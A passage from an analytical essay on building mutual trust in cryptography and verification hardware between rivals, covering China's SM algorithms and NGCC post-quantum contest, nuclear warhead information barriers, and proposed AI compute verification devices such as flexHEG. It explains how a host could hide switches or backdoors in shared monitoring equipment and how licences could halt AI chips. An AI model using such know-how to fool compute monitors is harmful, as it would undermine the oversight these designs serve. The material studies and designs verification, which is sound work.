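American industry and trade officials saw WAPI as protectionism. Anne Stevenson-Yang, who ran the US Information Technology Office in Beijing, said at the time that its real purpose was to promote certain Chinese companies over others. Cromer makes the legal case against it, citing WTO rules that oblige a member to base its technical regulations on an international standard where one exists, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate goal. Even then, the regulation must not restrict trade more than necessary. China could have licensed the cipher directly to every manufacturer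 on equal terms, but it made manufacturers get it from their competitors.

Bortzmeyer (2021), in *RFC 8998*, writes that a country may consider it dangerous to have only foreign-designed algorithms, and that Russia and the United States also recommend or impose national ones. Dual EC strengthens this argument for autonomy, since a government that trusted American and ISO standards in 2006 could have ended up with a random number generator that the NSA could probably predict.

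Chinese officials may well have wanted both autonomy and an advantage for domestic firms. Mail & Guardian's *China complains after encryption system rejected* (2006) describes WAPI as an effort to rely less on foreign technology and to give Chinese companies an edge. The licensing arrangement is the best evidence of protectionism, because autonomy requires only that China design the cipher. The old secrecy rule partly excuses the arrangement, since a government can show a secret cipher only to firms it trusts. But the cipher was going into millions of consumer devices, and Kerckhoffs would have expected it to leak from them.

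Publishing SM4 removed most of the commercial leverage China had from keeping the cipher secret. Anyone can now write SM4 software from the description, and Intel, which had threatened to leave China's Wi-Fi market over the cipher, builds SM4 instructions into some of its processors. A foreign vendor may still need Chinese certification, which can delay a product or keep it out of the market. American agencies also require validated encryption products, so a certification requirement alone does not show whether China's motive is security or commercial advantage.

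### One protocol for both families

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that protects most web traffic. Yang, who works at the Chinese company Ant Group, specified how its current version, TLS 1.3, can carry the SM algorithms. The document is also known as RFC 8998. A browser that supports both families would connect to a website like this:

1. The browser sends a list of the algorithm combinations it can use, each identified by a number. One number means SM4 with SM3, and another means AES-128 with SHA-256. It also sends a fresh public value for the SM2 curve, and can send one for an American curve.
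2. The website picks a combination. If its operator has not enabled the SM algorithms, it picks another from the list. If the two have nothing in common, the connection fails.
3. The website replies with its own value on the chosen curve. Both sides now calculate the same secret, much as Alice and Bob did with remainders.
4. To prove its identity, the website sends a *certificate*, in which a trusted authority vouches for its public key. It also signs a record of the exchange so far, so that nobody can secretly delete the stronger options from the browser's list. In the Chinese version, both the authority and the website sign with SM2 and SM3.
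5. Both sides encrypt everything that follows with SM4.

Even the Chinese version of TLS combines Chinese and non-Chinese standards. SM4 runs in a mode of operation that NIST specified, and Yang's rules forbid SM2's own key-exchange protocol and instead use the usual TLS procedure on the Chinese curve.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS, did not have to trust the SM algorithms for them to be used in the protocol. Yang published the specification as an independent submission, which the IETF expressly does not endorse, and the official registry of TLS numbers marks every SM entry as not recommended. Two rival families of algorithms can be used in one protocol as long as everyone agrees which algorithms each number identifies.

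But each connection uses only one family of algorithms. When an American browser connects to a Chinese website, one of them has to accept the other's algorithms. A verification device would always face this problem because it serves both the host and the verifier. It could sign every report with an algorithm from each family, like the paired post-quantum signatures suggested earlier, and encrypt the report twice, using AES with one key and SM4 with an independent key.

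Signing with both countries' algorithms would also reduce each side's worries about unexplained constants. Yang gives a 64-digit hexadecimal coefficient for the SM2 curve but doesn't say how it was chosen. The American P-256 curve has a similar problem, because its coefficient comes from hashing a seed that the NSA supplied and never explained. Nobody has shown that either curve is weak, and a forger would need weaknesses in both to fake the two signatures.

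The two sides would still have to trust whoever issues the certificates, the source of random numbers, and the software and chip that run the algorithms. *MemJam* (2017) describes an attack on SM4 code in an Intel library, which worked even though Intel had hardened the code against timing attacks. Another program running on the same processor core could recover the key by measuring small delays in memory access. Intel had implemented SM4 correctly, and the attack did not rely on any weakness in the cipher's mathematics. A device that signed with both families would keep both private keys on one chip, where a single leak of this kind could expose both.

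## China's open call for new algorithms, 2025 to 2026

China will have to replace some of the SM algorithms even if nobody distrusts them. SM2 and SM9 rely on elliptic curves, and a quantum computer large enough to break their Western counterparts would break them too. On February 5, 2025, China's Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards (ICCS) in Beijing invited proposals for successors from around the world. It called the contest the Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC).

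Yuchen Wang's *PQC in China and the development of PQC in Tongsuo* lists the 2018 National Cryptographic Algorithm Design Competition as the only earlier Chinese competition for post-quantum designs. The Chinese Association for Cryptologic Research ran it and had picked public-key designs for a second round by 2020. It was a smaller, national contest, whereas ICCS asked for foreign entries and encouraged designers to work in international teams.

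The Quantum Insider's *China Launches Its Own Quantum-Resistant Encryption Standards, Bypassing US Efforts* cites experts who think Chinese officials worry about American backdoors and want to be self-reliant, which could explain why China didn't adopt NIST's winners. But China could have addressed both concerns by designing new algorithms in private, as it did with SM4. An open call makes more sense if China also wants foreigners to trust the result. The WAPI vote had shown that a closed design process could lose China foreign support.

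### NGCC's rules and NIST's

Guilin Wang (2025) reported the announcement on NIST's forum within two days, in a post titled *China has just released "Announcement on Launching the Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)"*. John Mattsson, a regular contributor, asked whether ICCS would have public mailing lists, recorded workshops, public evaluation reports and comment periods like NIST's. He later asked whether it would publish the comments it received, because he usually comments only in public. Wang had no connection with ICCS, and nobody else in the thread answered.

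ICCS's *Introduction to Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)*, a slide deck from March 2026, answers part of the question. Most of the NGCC rules have counterparts in NIST's *Evaluation Criteria* and *Requirements for the Submission Packages*, which governed the 2016 contest.

| | NIST's post-quantum contest | NGCC |
|---|---|---|
| Draft criteria | Open to comment in 2016; NIST published the comments and a summary of changes | Open to worldwide comment from February 2025; ICCS issued feedback with the final version that October |
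| Time for new entries | Nearly a year | Under seven months, from October 9, 2025 to the end of April 2026 |
| Chance to correct an entry | NIST checked early entries and told teams what was missing | All teams could update their entries in May and June 2026 |
| Judges | A panel of NIST employees | Expert groups set up by ICCS |
| Comments on candidates | NIST posted all relevant ones in full | ICCS promised public mailing lists |
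| Organizer's own analysis | NIST promised to publish all its results | ICCS promised a status report after each round |

On paper the two contests are much alike. Both let outsiders attack the candidates and leave the choice to people whom the organizer appoints. ICCS's slides do not name its experts, and a foreign team that loses will want to know who they are. (Bernstein had to sue to see a list of NIST's team, so this is not a peculiarly Chinese problem.)

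ICCS also reserves the right to modify the winning algorithms and their implementations. This right appears only in the Chinese text of the bilingual slides. The English beside it covers only the status reports and the list of finalists. The omission may well be a translator's shortcut, but it is still unfortunate, because a change made after public review ends is a good place to hide a weakness. Even an honest change can weaken a design, as one did to ZUC just before its public review. NIST also made small changes to Kyber before standardizing it, but it published them in a draft and asked for comments. ICCS could remove most of the worry by promising to do the same.

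Mattsson also had technical complaints about the draft criteria. The criteria measured the difficulty of an attack by its running time and ignored memory, the same omission behind NIST's long argument over Kyber-512. He recommended multiplying the running time by the amount of hardware the attacker needs. He also thought the draft repeated a mistake from NIST's earlier hash competition by tying a hash function's strength to its output length. This kind of foreign comment is useful because it warned ICCS about errors NIST had already made.

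ICCS wants novel and diverse candidates, and the slides encourage "innovation in theories and structures". Although diversity is a safeguard, novelty is a security risk, as NIST found with HAWK.

### The first round

In September 2026 ICCS published 119 candidates, compared with the 69 that NIST accepted in 2017. ICCS had asked only for public-key algorithms and hash functions. It also plans a call for block ciphers, which it had not opened by March 2026. Neither AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) nor Chinese state television's coverage mentions a foreign entrant, so it is unclear whether the worldwide invitation attracted foreign designs.

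The call attracted attackers. Ivezic (2026), in *NGCC Round 1*, counted 104 public findings in the first three days. On day one, an AI-assisted sweep found bugs in the candidates' code. On day two, other researchers broke five of the designs outright.

Each team submits a mathematical description of its algorithm and a program that carries it out, and flaws in the two are very different kinds of failure. The program may read past the end of a block of memory, or run slightly faster when a digit of the secret key is zero. Either mistake can be serious for someone who uses that program, but the team can correct it quickly without changing the algorithm. If researchers break the algorithm itself, their attack works on every program that implements it correctly, and the team has to change the mathematics or withdraw.

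By the end of November, researchers at Tampere University in Finland and Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in China had compiled 556 findings, according to AsiaOne. They credited Chinese AI models with helping find 63 of these, including 25 critical ones. One model from the Chinese company Z.AI helped find 56 of the 63.

The average of nearly five findings per candidate mostly reflects how hard people looked. Cryptanalysts in 2017 had no AI models to read every entrant's code in a day. The number of broken designs is a better measure of the field's quality. Only five of NGCC's 119 designs have been broken so far, though that number will almost certainly grow. By Bernstein's count, 21 of NIST's 69 designs had been broken by the end of its first round, which lasted more than a year.

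The Shanghai AI Laboratory also tested some of the candidates with its own model. A 2026 report by the state broadcaster CCTV, *AI破解“抗量子密码” 网络安全何以保障*, credits the laboratory and its partners with finding more than 30 flaws in over ten schemes. AsiaOne mentions weaknesses in three proposals, whose designers the laboratory notified. The two figures may count different things, perhaps all flaws in one and only the most serious in the other. CCTV presented the flaws as a sign that the review was working, but Russia's delegates did not treat Perrin's discoveries about Kuznyechik that way.

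Bugs in an entrant's code matter little in the long run when the entry is a cipher, because each country can write its own program to run it. In a shared verification device, a coding error could help a cheat as much as a broken cipher would. Judges of a hardware contest would therefore have to take the first day's findings as seriously as the second day's.

### Foreign reviewers in Nanjing

On November 28 and 29, 2026, Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University held a conference in Nanjing on how banks and insurers should move to post-quantum algorithms. It was the first international conference at which Chinese and foreign experts publicly reviewed the NGCC candidates, as Pan (2026) reported for the Xinhua news agency in *后量子密码国际会议在南京举行 聚焦金融业密码迁移路径*.

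Markku-Juhani Saarinen of Tampere, who had refuted the false attack on HAWK that summer, spoke about the security of the candidates' implementations. Li Peigen, from a mathematics institute in Beijing, covered *multivariate* signatures, the family that includes Rainbow and UOV. Other speakers discussed estimating the strength of lattice schemes and analysing signatures.

NIST's Dustin Moody also spoke, describing NIST's progress with its own standards. He did not review or endorse the Chinese candidates, but the programme included both NIST's work and China's in a year when the United States and China were arguing about AI chips.

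Jintai Ding, who now heads the university's school of mathematics and physics, hosted the meeting. Xinhua calls Ding a core designer of the Kyber standard, and Yuchen Wang credits Ding as a co-inventor. Few other people have worked on so many of NIST's candidates and could also bring the head of NIST's project onto a programme in Nanjing. The meeting is evidence that such cooperation is possible, but it may depend on a handful of people with careers in both countries.

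### How Chinese reviewers broke Malaysia's KAZ

Malaysia's national contest, MySEAL 2.0, shows why a country might want foreigners to attack its candidates. In January 2026, *Breaking the KAZ Suite* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) described attacks on all four of the contest's post-quantum schemes, which belong to a family called KAZ. Three of the paper's authors work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the fourth at a subsidiary of China Telecom.

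Three of the KAZ schemes do their arithmetic with remainders, as Alice and Bob did, but they divide by a product of small consecutive primes. In a toy version, the modulus is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. The public base is 17, the secret exponent is 11, and the public result is the remainder of 17¹¹, which is 173. An attacker can recover the exponent one prime at a time:

1. Divided by 7, the base and the result leave 3 and 5. Powers of 3 repeat every six steps, and the fifth one leaves 5. The secret must therefore leave 5 when divided by 6.
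2. Divided by 5, they leave 2 and 3. Powers of 2 repeat every four steps, and the third one leaves 3. The secret must leave 3 when divided by 4.
3. The smallest number that fits both is 11.

Making a modulus of this kind larger only adds more small problems that are each easy to solve. Huang and colleagues used this weakness to recover private keys for KAZ's two key-establishment schemes. Their attack on the newer signature scheme required two signatures and lattice mathematics, but they could forge signatures for the older one from the public key alone. Every attack took less than a second on a MacBook, even at the security level meant to match a 256-bit key.

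KAZ was a weak design, and Malaysian cryptanalysts might eventually have found the same flaws. Foreign review exposed them before Malaysia had built anything on the schemes. Malaysia also did not need to trust the Chinese researchers, because anyone can run a working attack and see whether it produces the key. An assurance that a design is safe, by contrast, is only as reliable as the person who gives it. Hostile states can therefore share the work of attacking designs more easily than any other part of a competition.

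### Structured and unstructured lattices

Chinese and Western cryptographers disagree about algorithm design as well as who should run the contest. Chen (2026) reports in *China likely to have standards for post-quantum crytography in 3 years* that Chinese researchers have concentrated on "structureless" lattice schemes such as S-Cloud+. Wang Xiaoyun, the designer of SM3, said that standards based on algebraic lattices suffer "some degree of security degradation" and that structureless ones basically do not.

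Both kinds start with a public square table of numbers. The key's owner multiplies the table by a secret list of numbers, adds small random errors and publishes the result. Anyone could find the secret list with school algebra if there were no errors, but nobody has published a feasible way to find it when there are errors and hundreds of unknowns.

In an unstructured scheme every number in the table is independent. A structured scheme builds the table out of a few short lists. With three numbers, it might look like this:

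| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| −4 | 3 | 1 |
| −1 | −4 | 3 |

Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front and its sign reversed, so three numbers determine all nine. This pattern makes the scheme small and fast, but an attacker might exploit its symmetry, as happened to HAWK.

FrodoKEM, an unstructured scheme, was among the 15 designs left in NIST's contest in July 2020. Comparing it with Kyber gives an idea of the drawbacks of doing without structure. The smallest versions of both schemes aim for the strength of AES-128.

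| | Kyber-512 | FrodoKEM-640 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent numbers in the table | 1,024 | 409,600 |
| Public key | 800 bytes | 9,616 bytes |
| Encrypted message carrying the shared key | 768 bytes | 9,720 bytes |

In both schemes, the two sides generate the table from a short seed instead of sending it, but FrodoKEM has to generate 400 times as many numbers as Kyber. Making a FrodoKEM key then takes about 3.3 million multiplications, while Kyber's pattern allows a shortcut that needs only several thousand. The difference matters for a busy website or a bank card. A verification device that opens a few connections a day could use FrodoKEM, the more cautious choice, because sending an extra 18 kilobytes each time would have no noticeable effect.

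On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published new evidence on structure in four papers on lattices, with results found by an unreleased Claude model. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm that attacks certain lattice problems. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026) gives Cloudflare's estimate that the algorithm would need at least billions of error-corrected *qubits*, the basic units of a quantum computer. The algorithm takes vastly more computation against NIST's lattice standards than the best earlier attacks, though the outside group that reviewed it expects improvements.

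Wang Anyu of Tsinghua University told CCTV that the algorithm poses no practical threat but shows that the structure underlying the main American standards is less solid than people had thought. That assessment seems fair. Wang Xiaoyun's term "degradation" seems too strong, since even the new algorithm does not reduce the computation needed to break Kyber. Neither is a neutral judge, because both work at Tsinghua, where a team has designed its own unstructured scheme. LAC, the Chinese entry that went furthest in NIST's contest, also relied on structure.

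If China standardizes an unstructured lattice scheme, the two countries' choices will complement each other better than AES and SM4 do. A connection that combined Kyber with the Chinese scheme would stay secure against an attack that exploits the structure of Kyber's lattices, but it would also need something like HQC to withstand a breakthrough against lattices in general.

### Attacks that nobody publishes

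On December 2, 2026, the NSA told operators of American national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms, after AI companies privately disclosed discoveries that affect some of the cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had found these weaknesses separately from the lattice papers. They said NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected and the public faced no immediate threat. They did not name the affected algorithms and are not publishing their methods.

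One cryptographer infers from the NSA's list of things to check that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably much weaker than people believed. The security firm Bitsight reads the same list as a plain inventory. If the cryptographer is right, the discovery may well matter to China, because its SM2 standard uses a 256-bit curve.

Keeping the methods secret while people replace vulnerable systems is a reasonable precaution. For Beijing, though, it means American companies have told the American government about attacks that Chinese cryptographers cannot examine, much as IBM and the NSA once shared secret knowledge of differential cryptanalysis. Open competitions work because people who find an attack usually want to publish it, but neither NIST nor ICCS can force them to.

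## Nuclear inspection equipment designed for both sides to trust

In the 1990s, American and Russian engineers set out to build an instrument that both countries could trust near some of their most secret objects. Their work is the closest precedent for a shared verification device.

Such an instrument is needed when a state promises to dismantle nuclear warheads. The state could keep a weapon and present a sealed container with something else inside. An inspector with a good radiation detector might notice the substitution, but would learn too much about real warheads. Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays, and the pattern of energies depends on the material's composition, mass and shape, so a full measurement could help someone work out the weapon's design. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping other states acquire these weapons, so the host may be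 legally obliged to keep the measurement secret.

The usual solution is an *information barrier*, which makes the measurement inside a closed system and shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as a red or green light. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes two kinds. An *attribute* system checks the object against agreed thresholds. If the threshold is 2 kg of plutonium, objects containing 2.4 kg and 3.9 kg both get a green light, and the inspector cannot tell them apart. A *template* system compares the object with a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one that inspectors picked at random from the missiles in service. Templates allow simpler detectors, but the template is itself secret, and someone has to store it.

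### Authentication and certification

Because a light is easy to rig, engineers distinguish between two tasks, certification and authentication. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) defines both. In *certification*, the host makes sure that the equipment will not release sensitive information. In *authentication*, the verifier gains confidence that the equipment reports the true state of the object.

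Either duty is fairly easy to carry out on its own, but each side wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private before the measurement, because whoever goes last could add a backdoor. After the measurement, the equipment may contain secrets, so the host will not let the verifier take it home.

The two sides want much the same design. MacArthur and colleagues, who worked at the American weapons laboratory Los Alamos, list its features as simplicity, minimal functions, complete documentation and parts that people can fully inspect. Neither side should be able to include a component that the other does not understand. However, MacArthur and colleagues assume that both states are committed to making the agreement work, which would be risky to assume in an AI agreement between rivals.

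### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material around the world, started the Trilateral Initiative in September 1996. They wanted the IAEA to be able to confirm that plutonium released from weapons programmes never went back into weapons. According to *Verifying Warhead* (2018), a history from the British research organization VERTIC, the three parties considered checking whether an object was a real warhead component, but rejected this as too great a security risk. They settled for confirming that a container held enough plutonium of the right kind.

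Their experts found that every existing measurement method could reveal secrets if inspectors saw the raw data, so they agreed on three yes-or-no questions:

- Is plutonium present?
- Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, as in weapons material?
- Is the mass above an agreed threshold?

American laboratories built two prototypes and demonstrated them in 1999 and 2000. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001) report in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* that both prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the barrier hid the diagnostic information. The engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes. A barrier that hides data from inspectors also makes faults harder for engineers to diagnose, and an inspector may find it hard to tell a fault from an attempt to cheat.

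Experts from all three parties then wrote specifications for a system called AVNG. Its computers would have no hard drives and would run software from memory chips that nobody could rewrite. If anyone opened the system while it was in secure mode, a separate circuit would cut the power and erase the measurements.

They had more trouble agreeing on who should supply the equipment. If the IAEA built it, the host would want to review it, which might take as long as 18 months. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) adds that a state that found the equipment unacceptable might not say why, or might never return it. Alternatively, the states could build several copies, and the IAEA could take one away to examine it, and seal the others. The group thought this more workable but had not settled the question when the project ended.

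The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002, after nearly 200 meetings, because new governments in Washington and Moscow had lost interest. The two countries had also disagreed about what to submit for inspection. The Americans wanted to submit whole *pits*, the plutonium cores of warheads, while the Russians wanted to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls first. The official conclusion was that the project had succeeded and that each state could now negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA. Those negotiations never took place, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*. VERTIC's history describes the project's final technical report as still confidential.

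### The AVNG demonstration in Sarov

American and Russian laboratories kept working on the AVNG without the IAEA. VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons centre in Sarov, built it under a contract with Los Alamos and demonstrated it in June 2009. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010), written by Americans and Russians, describes how it worked.

The AVNG had two computers. The measurement computer analysed the radiation, and the control computer showed the full data only if the object was not secret. Data could pass from the measurement computer to the control computer but not back, so the measurement computer could not learn from the control computer whether an object was secret. This gave inspectors reason to think that if the system worked correctly on ordinary plutonium, where they could check the results, it would also work correctly on secret objects. A host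 might still hide a trigger in the object itself, such as an extra radioactive source that the measurement software was secretly written to detect.

The American observers stayed outside the measurement room, in a conference room elsewhere at the centre with a telephone. Each afternoon they watched a video of that morning's measurements. To check that the video was genuine, they telephoned the operators at unpredictable moments and asked them to smile and wave. They also handed over objects, such as an airline baggage tag, that had to appear on the screen. They chose which plutonium sample the operators would measure next, and once asked for a calibration run with an empty container in place of the one with the radioactive sources. The displays in the video matched their choices each time.

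The samples came from a Russian plant. American experts had confirmed an analysis of the test data, and a seal on each container showed whether anyone had opened it since.

These precautions made it more likely that the observers were watching a working AVNG, but were much weaker evidence that it contained nothing else. Although the observers knew the design well from years of joint meetings, Thron and colleagues mention choosing electronic modules at random for inspection only as a possibility. According to Mayhew, the demonstrations satisfied Russian security officials, so the host's concerns were better addressed than the verifier's. The IAEA would still have had to authenticate the equipment for itself, and no treaty has used it.

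### The UK–Norway Initiative

In 2006, experts from Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, began reviewing British research on verifying the dismantling of warheads. They complained that discussion of information barriers had mostly been limited to government scientists in nuclear-weapon states. Other countries might therefore distrust the results even if the equipment worked. The Norwegians wanted non-nuclear states involved early and asked whether those states could help make the equipment, since nuclear states tended to insist on making any equipment used on their warheads.

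In 2007 Britain and Norway started designing an information barrier together. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment built one prototype and two Norwegian institutes built another from the same design. Both used standard commercial electronics in separate modules. Before a measurement, an inspector could ask the host to replace any module, and then examine the one removed. After a measurement, the inspector could examine every module except the one that had processed the data.

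The first field test took place in June 2009 at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. Norway played the nuclear state "Torland" and Britain played the inspecting state "Luvania". The "warhead" contained cobalt-60, a common radioactive source, so nobody could learn anything about real weapons. Both prototypes worked. But *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a paper by the two countries, records that the host supplied all the equipment used inside the facility and that the exercise left out authenticating it. Nobody playing the host tried to cheat, either. The exercise gave inspectors useful practice, but it did not test whether the device could withstand a dishonest host.

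A less friendly exercise followed in Britain in December 2010, this time with Norwegians as the inspectors. The organizers told the host to put security first and volunteer no information. The inspectors did not receive plans of the building or details of how the warhead container was made, so they could not judge whether the host might fool the detector, and they never developed a suitable inspection plan. Inspectors at an AI facility could have the same problem, even with a power meter that worked correctly, if they did not know which other cables entered the room.

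The two countries then adapted the barrier to check whether plutonium was weapons-grade. They tested it on samples of a few hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved its accuracy and tested it again on standard samples in 2014. They also wrote the software twice to find out which version was easier to authenticate. One version was in the high-level language Ada and the other was in assembly language, which is much closer to the instructions the processor runs.

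Unlike the Trilateral partners, Britain and Norway published their hardware diagrams and software. Norwegian researchers later studied the published method, and *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (Syed, Hustveit et al., 2021) describes a test of it on used reactor fuel. Some of the team behind that test came from an institute that had helped build the original, so it was only partly an outside check.

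No treaty has used the barrier. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by the two countries that developed the barrier, stresses that it is a research tool and would be challenging to use in a real inspection. Their cooperation shows that a nuclear and a non-nuclear state can design such a device together without exchanging secrets. But Britain and Norway are close allies, so it is weaker evidence of what the United States and China could do.

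### Random selection

MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues (2010), in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, examine a practice that lets the verifier take equipment apart without endangering the host's secrets. Combined with joint design, it works like this:

1. The two sides agree on a design and produce several identical units. The host checks that none of them will leak information.
2. The verifier picks one unit at random for the measurement and at least one more to take home. The remaining units go into storage under both sides' seals.
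3. In its own laboratory, the verifier dismantles the second unit and compares it with the agreed design, with no time limit and nobody watching.
4. Both sides test the first unit on site and then use it on the secret object.

The host can let the second unit go because it has never been near a warhead. If every unit contains a hidden switch that turns the light green, the verifier can find one by dismantling that unit in its laboratory. If the host puts the switch in only a few units, it can't know which ones the verifier will pick, so the verifier may use an unaltered unit for the measurement and dismantle an altered one.

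Random selection has two limitations. The verifier must still be able to recognize a hidden switch in a unit it examines. And the result applies to the unit in use only if nobody has altered that unit since the selection, which is hard to ensure when it sits in the host's facility, far from the border. MacArthur and colleagues conclude that the practice changes the authentication problem without solving it. It removes the limits on time and access but makes it more important to keep track of the equipment.

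Measuring a warhead takes minutes or hours, and inspectors can watch or seal the equipment while it runs. An AI verification device might run in a data centre for years. The verifier would have to rely on seals for all that time, or keep replacing units and taking the old ones home, which the host would allow only if the old units retained no secrets.

On-site tests can fill only part of the gap. Ideally, the inspector would test the chosen unit on an object whose contents the host did not know. MacArthur and colleagues found it hard to think of a way to do this, because these objects contain kilograms of plutonium and the host controls the building. In 2012 they knew of no comprehensive study of which on-site tests a host could allow.

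### A detector built around a 1970s processor

At Princeton University, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser developed a detector that they tried to make easier to understand when dismantled. Most earlier teams had praised simplicity, but few had built a simple device. Kütt and Glaser argue that after thirty years of research, nobody had demonstrated an information barrier that satisfied both host and inspector, and they blame a lack of trust in the electronics.

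| Prototype | Processor | Clock speed | Operating software |
|---|---|---|---|
| American system with six attributes, 2000 | Intel 386SX and 486DX | 25 and 66 MHz | DOS and Windows |
| UK–Norway | ATmega2560 | 16 MHz | Custom |
| IBX, Kütt and Glaser's first attempt, 2015 | Xilinx Zynq-7010 | 866 MHz | Linux |
| IBX II, 2019 | MOS 6502 | 1 MHz | Apple IIe's built-in software |

The 6502 processor ran many early home computers and arcade machines. It has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor, and its features are about 8 microns wide. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, drawn its complete circuit and built a working replica from separate transistors. So few transistors leave very little room to hide an extra function. The chip's age also helps, because its designers in the 1970s could hardly have planted a backdoor for a warhead detector that nobody had yet imagined.

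IBX II is an Apple IIe with two added circuit cards and a standard radiation detector. It records 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them by energy and merges the results into 12 bins. It compares the measured count in each bin, *M*, with the template's count, *T*, by summing (*M* − *T*)²/*T* over the bins. Suppose there were only two bins, with template counts of 400 and 100. An object that gave 410 and 90 would score 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and one that gave 350 and 150 would score 6.25 + 25 = 31.25. The parties would agree on the maximum score that gets a green light.

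Kütt and Glaser used cobalt-60 as the genuine object. The fake was the same cobalt with a weak caesium source added. They measured each 150 times, and the scores fell into two clearly separate groups. At the radiation levels they expect in an inspection, a measurement would take two to three minutes. They published their circuit diagrams, software and data.

The experiment showed that a very primitive computer can do the job. It did not involve a warhead, or a host and inspector who distrusted each other, and no treaty has adopted the detector. Counting transistors would not be enough to check its hardware, because manufacturers still make the 6502, and a chip with that label could be a recent one with something added. Kütt and Glaser planned to look into X-ray imaging and ways of proving a chip's age. Their high-voltage supply was a ready-made module, which they say they could replace with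 simpler parts.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) objects that the software needs authenticating as well, since vintage computers ease the problem but still depend on a stored program. It describes an information barrier made of analogue circuits, which distinguished highly enriched uranium from a depleted-uranium fake. *Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser, 2018) proposes storing secrets on punched cards, which people can see and destroy.

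Old processors could do only some of the work of checking AI chips. IBX II needs about 50 microseconds to record one gamma ray, which limits it to 20,000 a second. A similar machine could read a power meter, but it could not keep up with the data passing through the network cables in a modern data centre.

### Why nobody held an open contest

Secrecy is one reason these were small joint projects. The Trilateral partners restricted their documents to themselves, and only governments could say what a warhead measurement might reveal. Outsiders would also have had trouble testing their ideas. Anyone with a computer can attack a cipher, but even the American weapons laboratories found it hard to get enough different plutonium samples to test their prototypes. The only possible customers were a few governments, and any of them could have vetoed the winner of a competition.

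Outside review was therefore limited. VERTIC observed the UK–Norway exercises, and in 2011 experts from twelve non-nuclear states and the United States discussed the project at a workshop in London. They broadly agreed that equipment both sides could trust still needed major development. The Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, was about software for an imaginary information barrier in 2015. Kütt and Glaser presented their work at a hacker congress in 2017.

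The contest was the closest equivalent to the public attacks that ciphers face, but it covered only software, for a device that did not exist. The parts for the first IBX cost about $700. Red Pitaya's *Nuclear warhead verification* describes its makers' hope that outside experts would use it to look for weaknesses in hardware as well. The makers could offer those experts a cheap detector, but no warhead to test it on. A contest for AI verification hardware would be easier for entrants, because they could buy or rent many of the chips that the devices are supposed to check.

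## The AI verification hardware now proposed

Engineers have published detailed designs for AI verification hardware, but none describes a complete working system. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

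The statement does not name any particular tool. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, argues for verification hardware and describes work by Amodo and the startup Lucid Computing. Engineers could try to check, for example, that a set of chips is only running finished models, not training new ones, or that a training run follows an agreed procedure. Amodo wants governments and companies to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one claim.

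Two of the most detailed proposals differ in what rivals would need to share. A design called flexHEG would put a device that both states trust next to every AI chip. The other would let each state use its own computers and would require the two to agree mainly on a procedure.

### flexHEG, a device for both sides

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called FlexHEG, which adds a small *guarantee processor* between the AI chip and everything outside it. The processor can read the data and instructions going in and out of the chip. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds the chip and the processor. The processor can sign a certificate stating, for example, that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. Its design would be open source,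 so that any state could look for backdoors.

The rules the processor checks would be software, because nobody knows what an agreement will need to limit in five years. For example, five states could each hold a signing key, and any four could change the rules. When a new version arrives, the processor computes its hash, checks the signatures against its list of the five states, ignores duplicates and installs the version if at least four are valid. An update can also change who has to sign the next one. With only two states, both would have to sign, so either could block the repair of a flaw it was exploiting.

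A host could refuse to install an update it disliked. To prevent this, the processor could require a new licence every few months and stop the AI chip if none arrived. Whoever issues the licences could then shut down a data centre by withholding them, which is very close to what the Chinese regulator said it feared from the H20. Petrie and colleagues also describe a version that only verifies and cannot stop the chip, which a host worried about a shutdown would be much more likely to accept.

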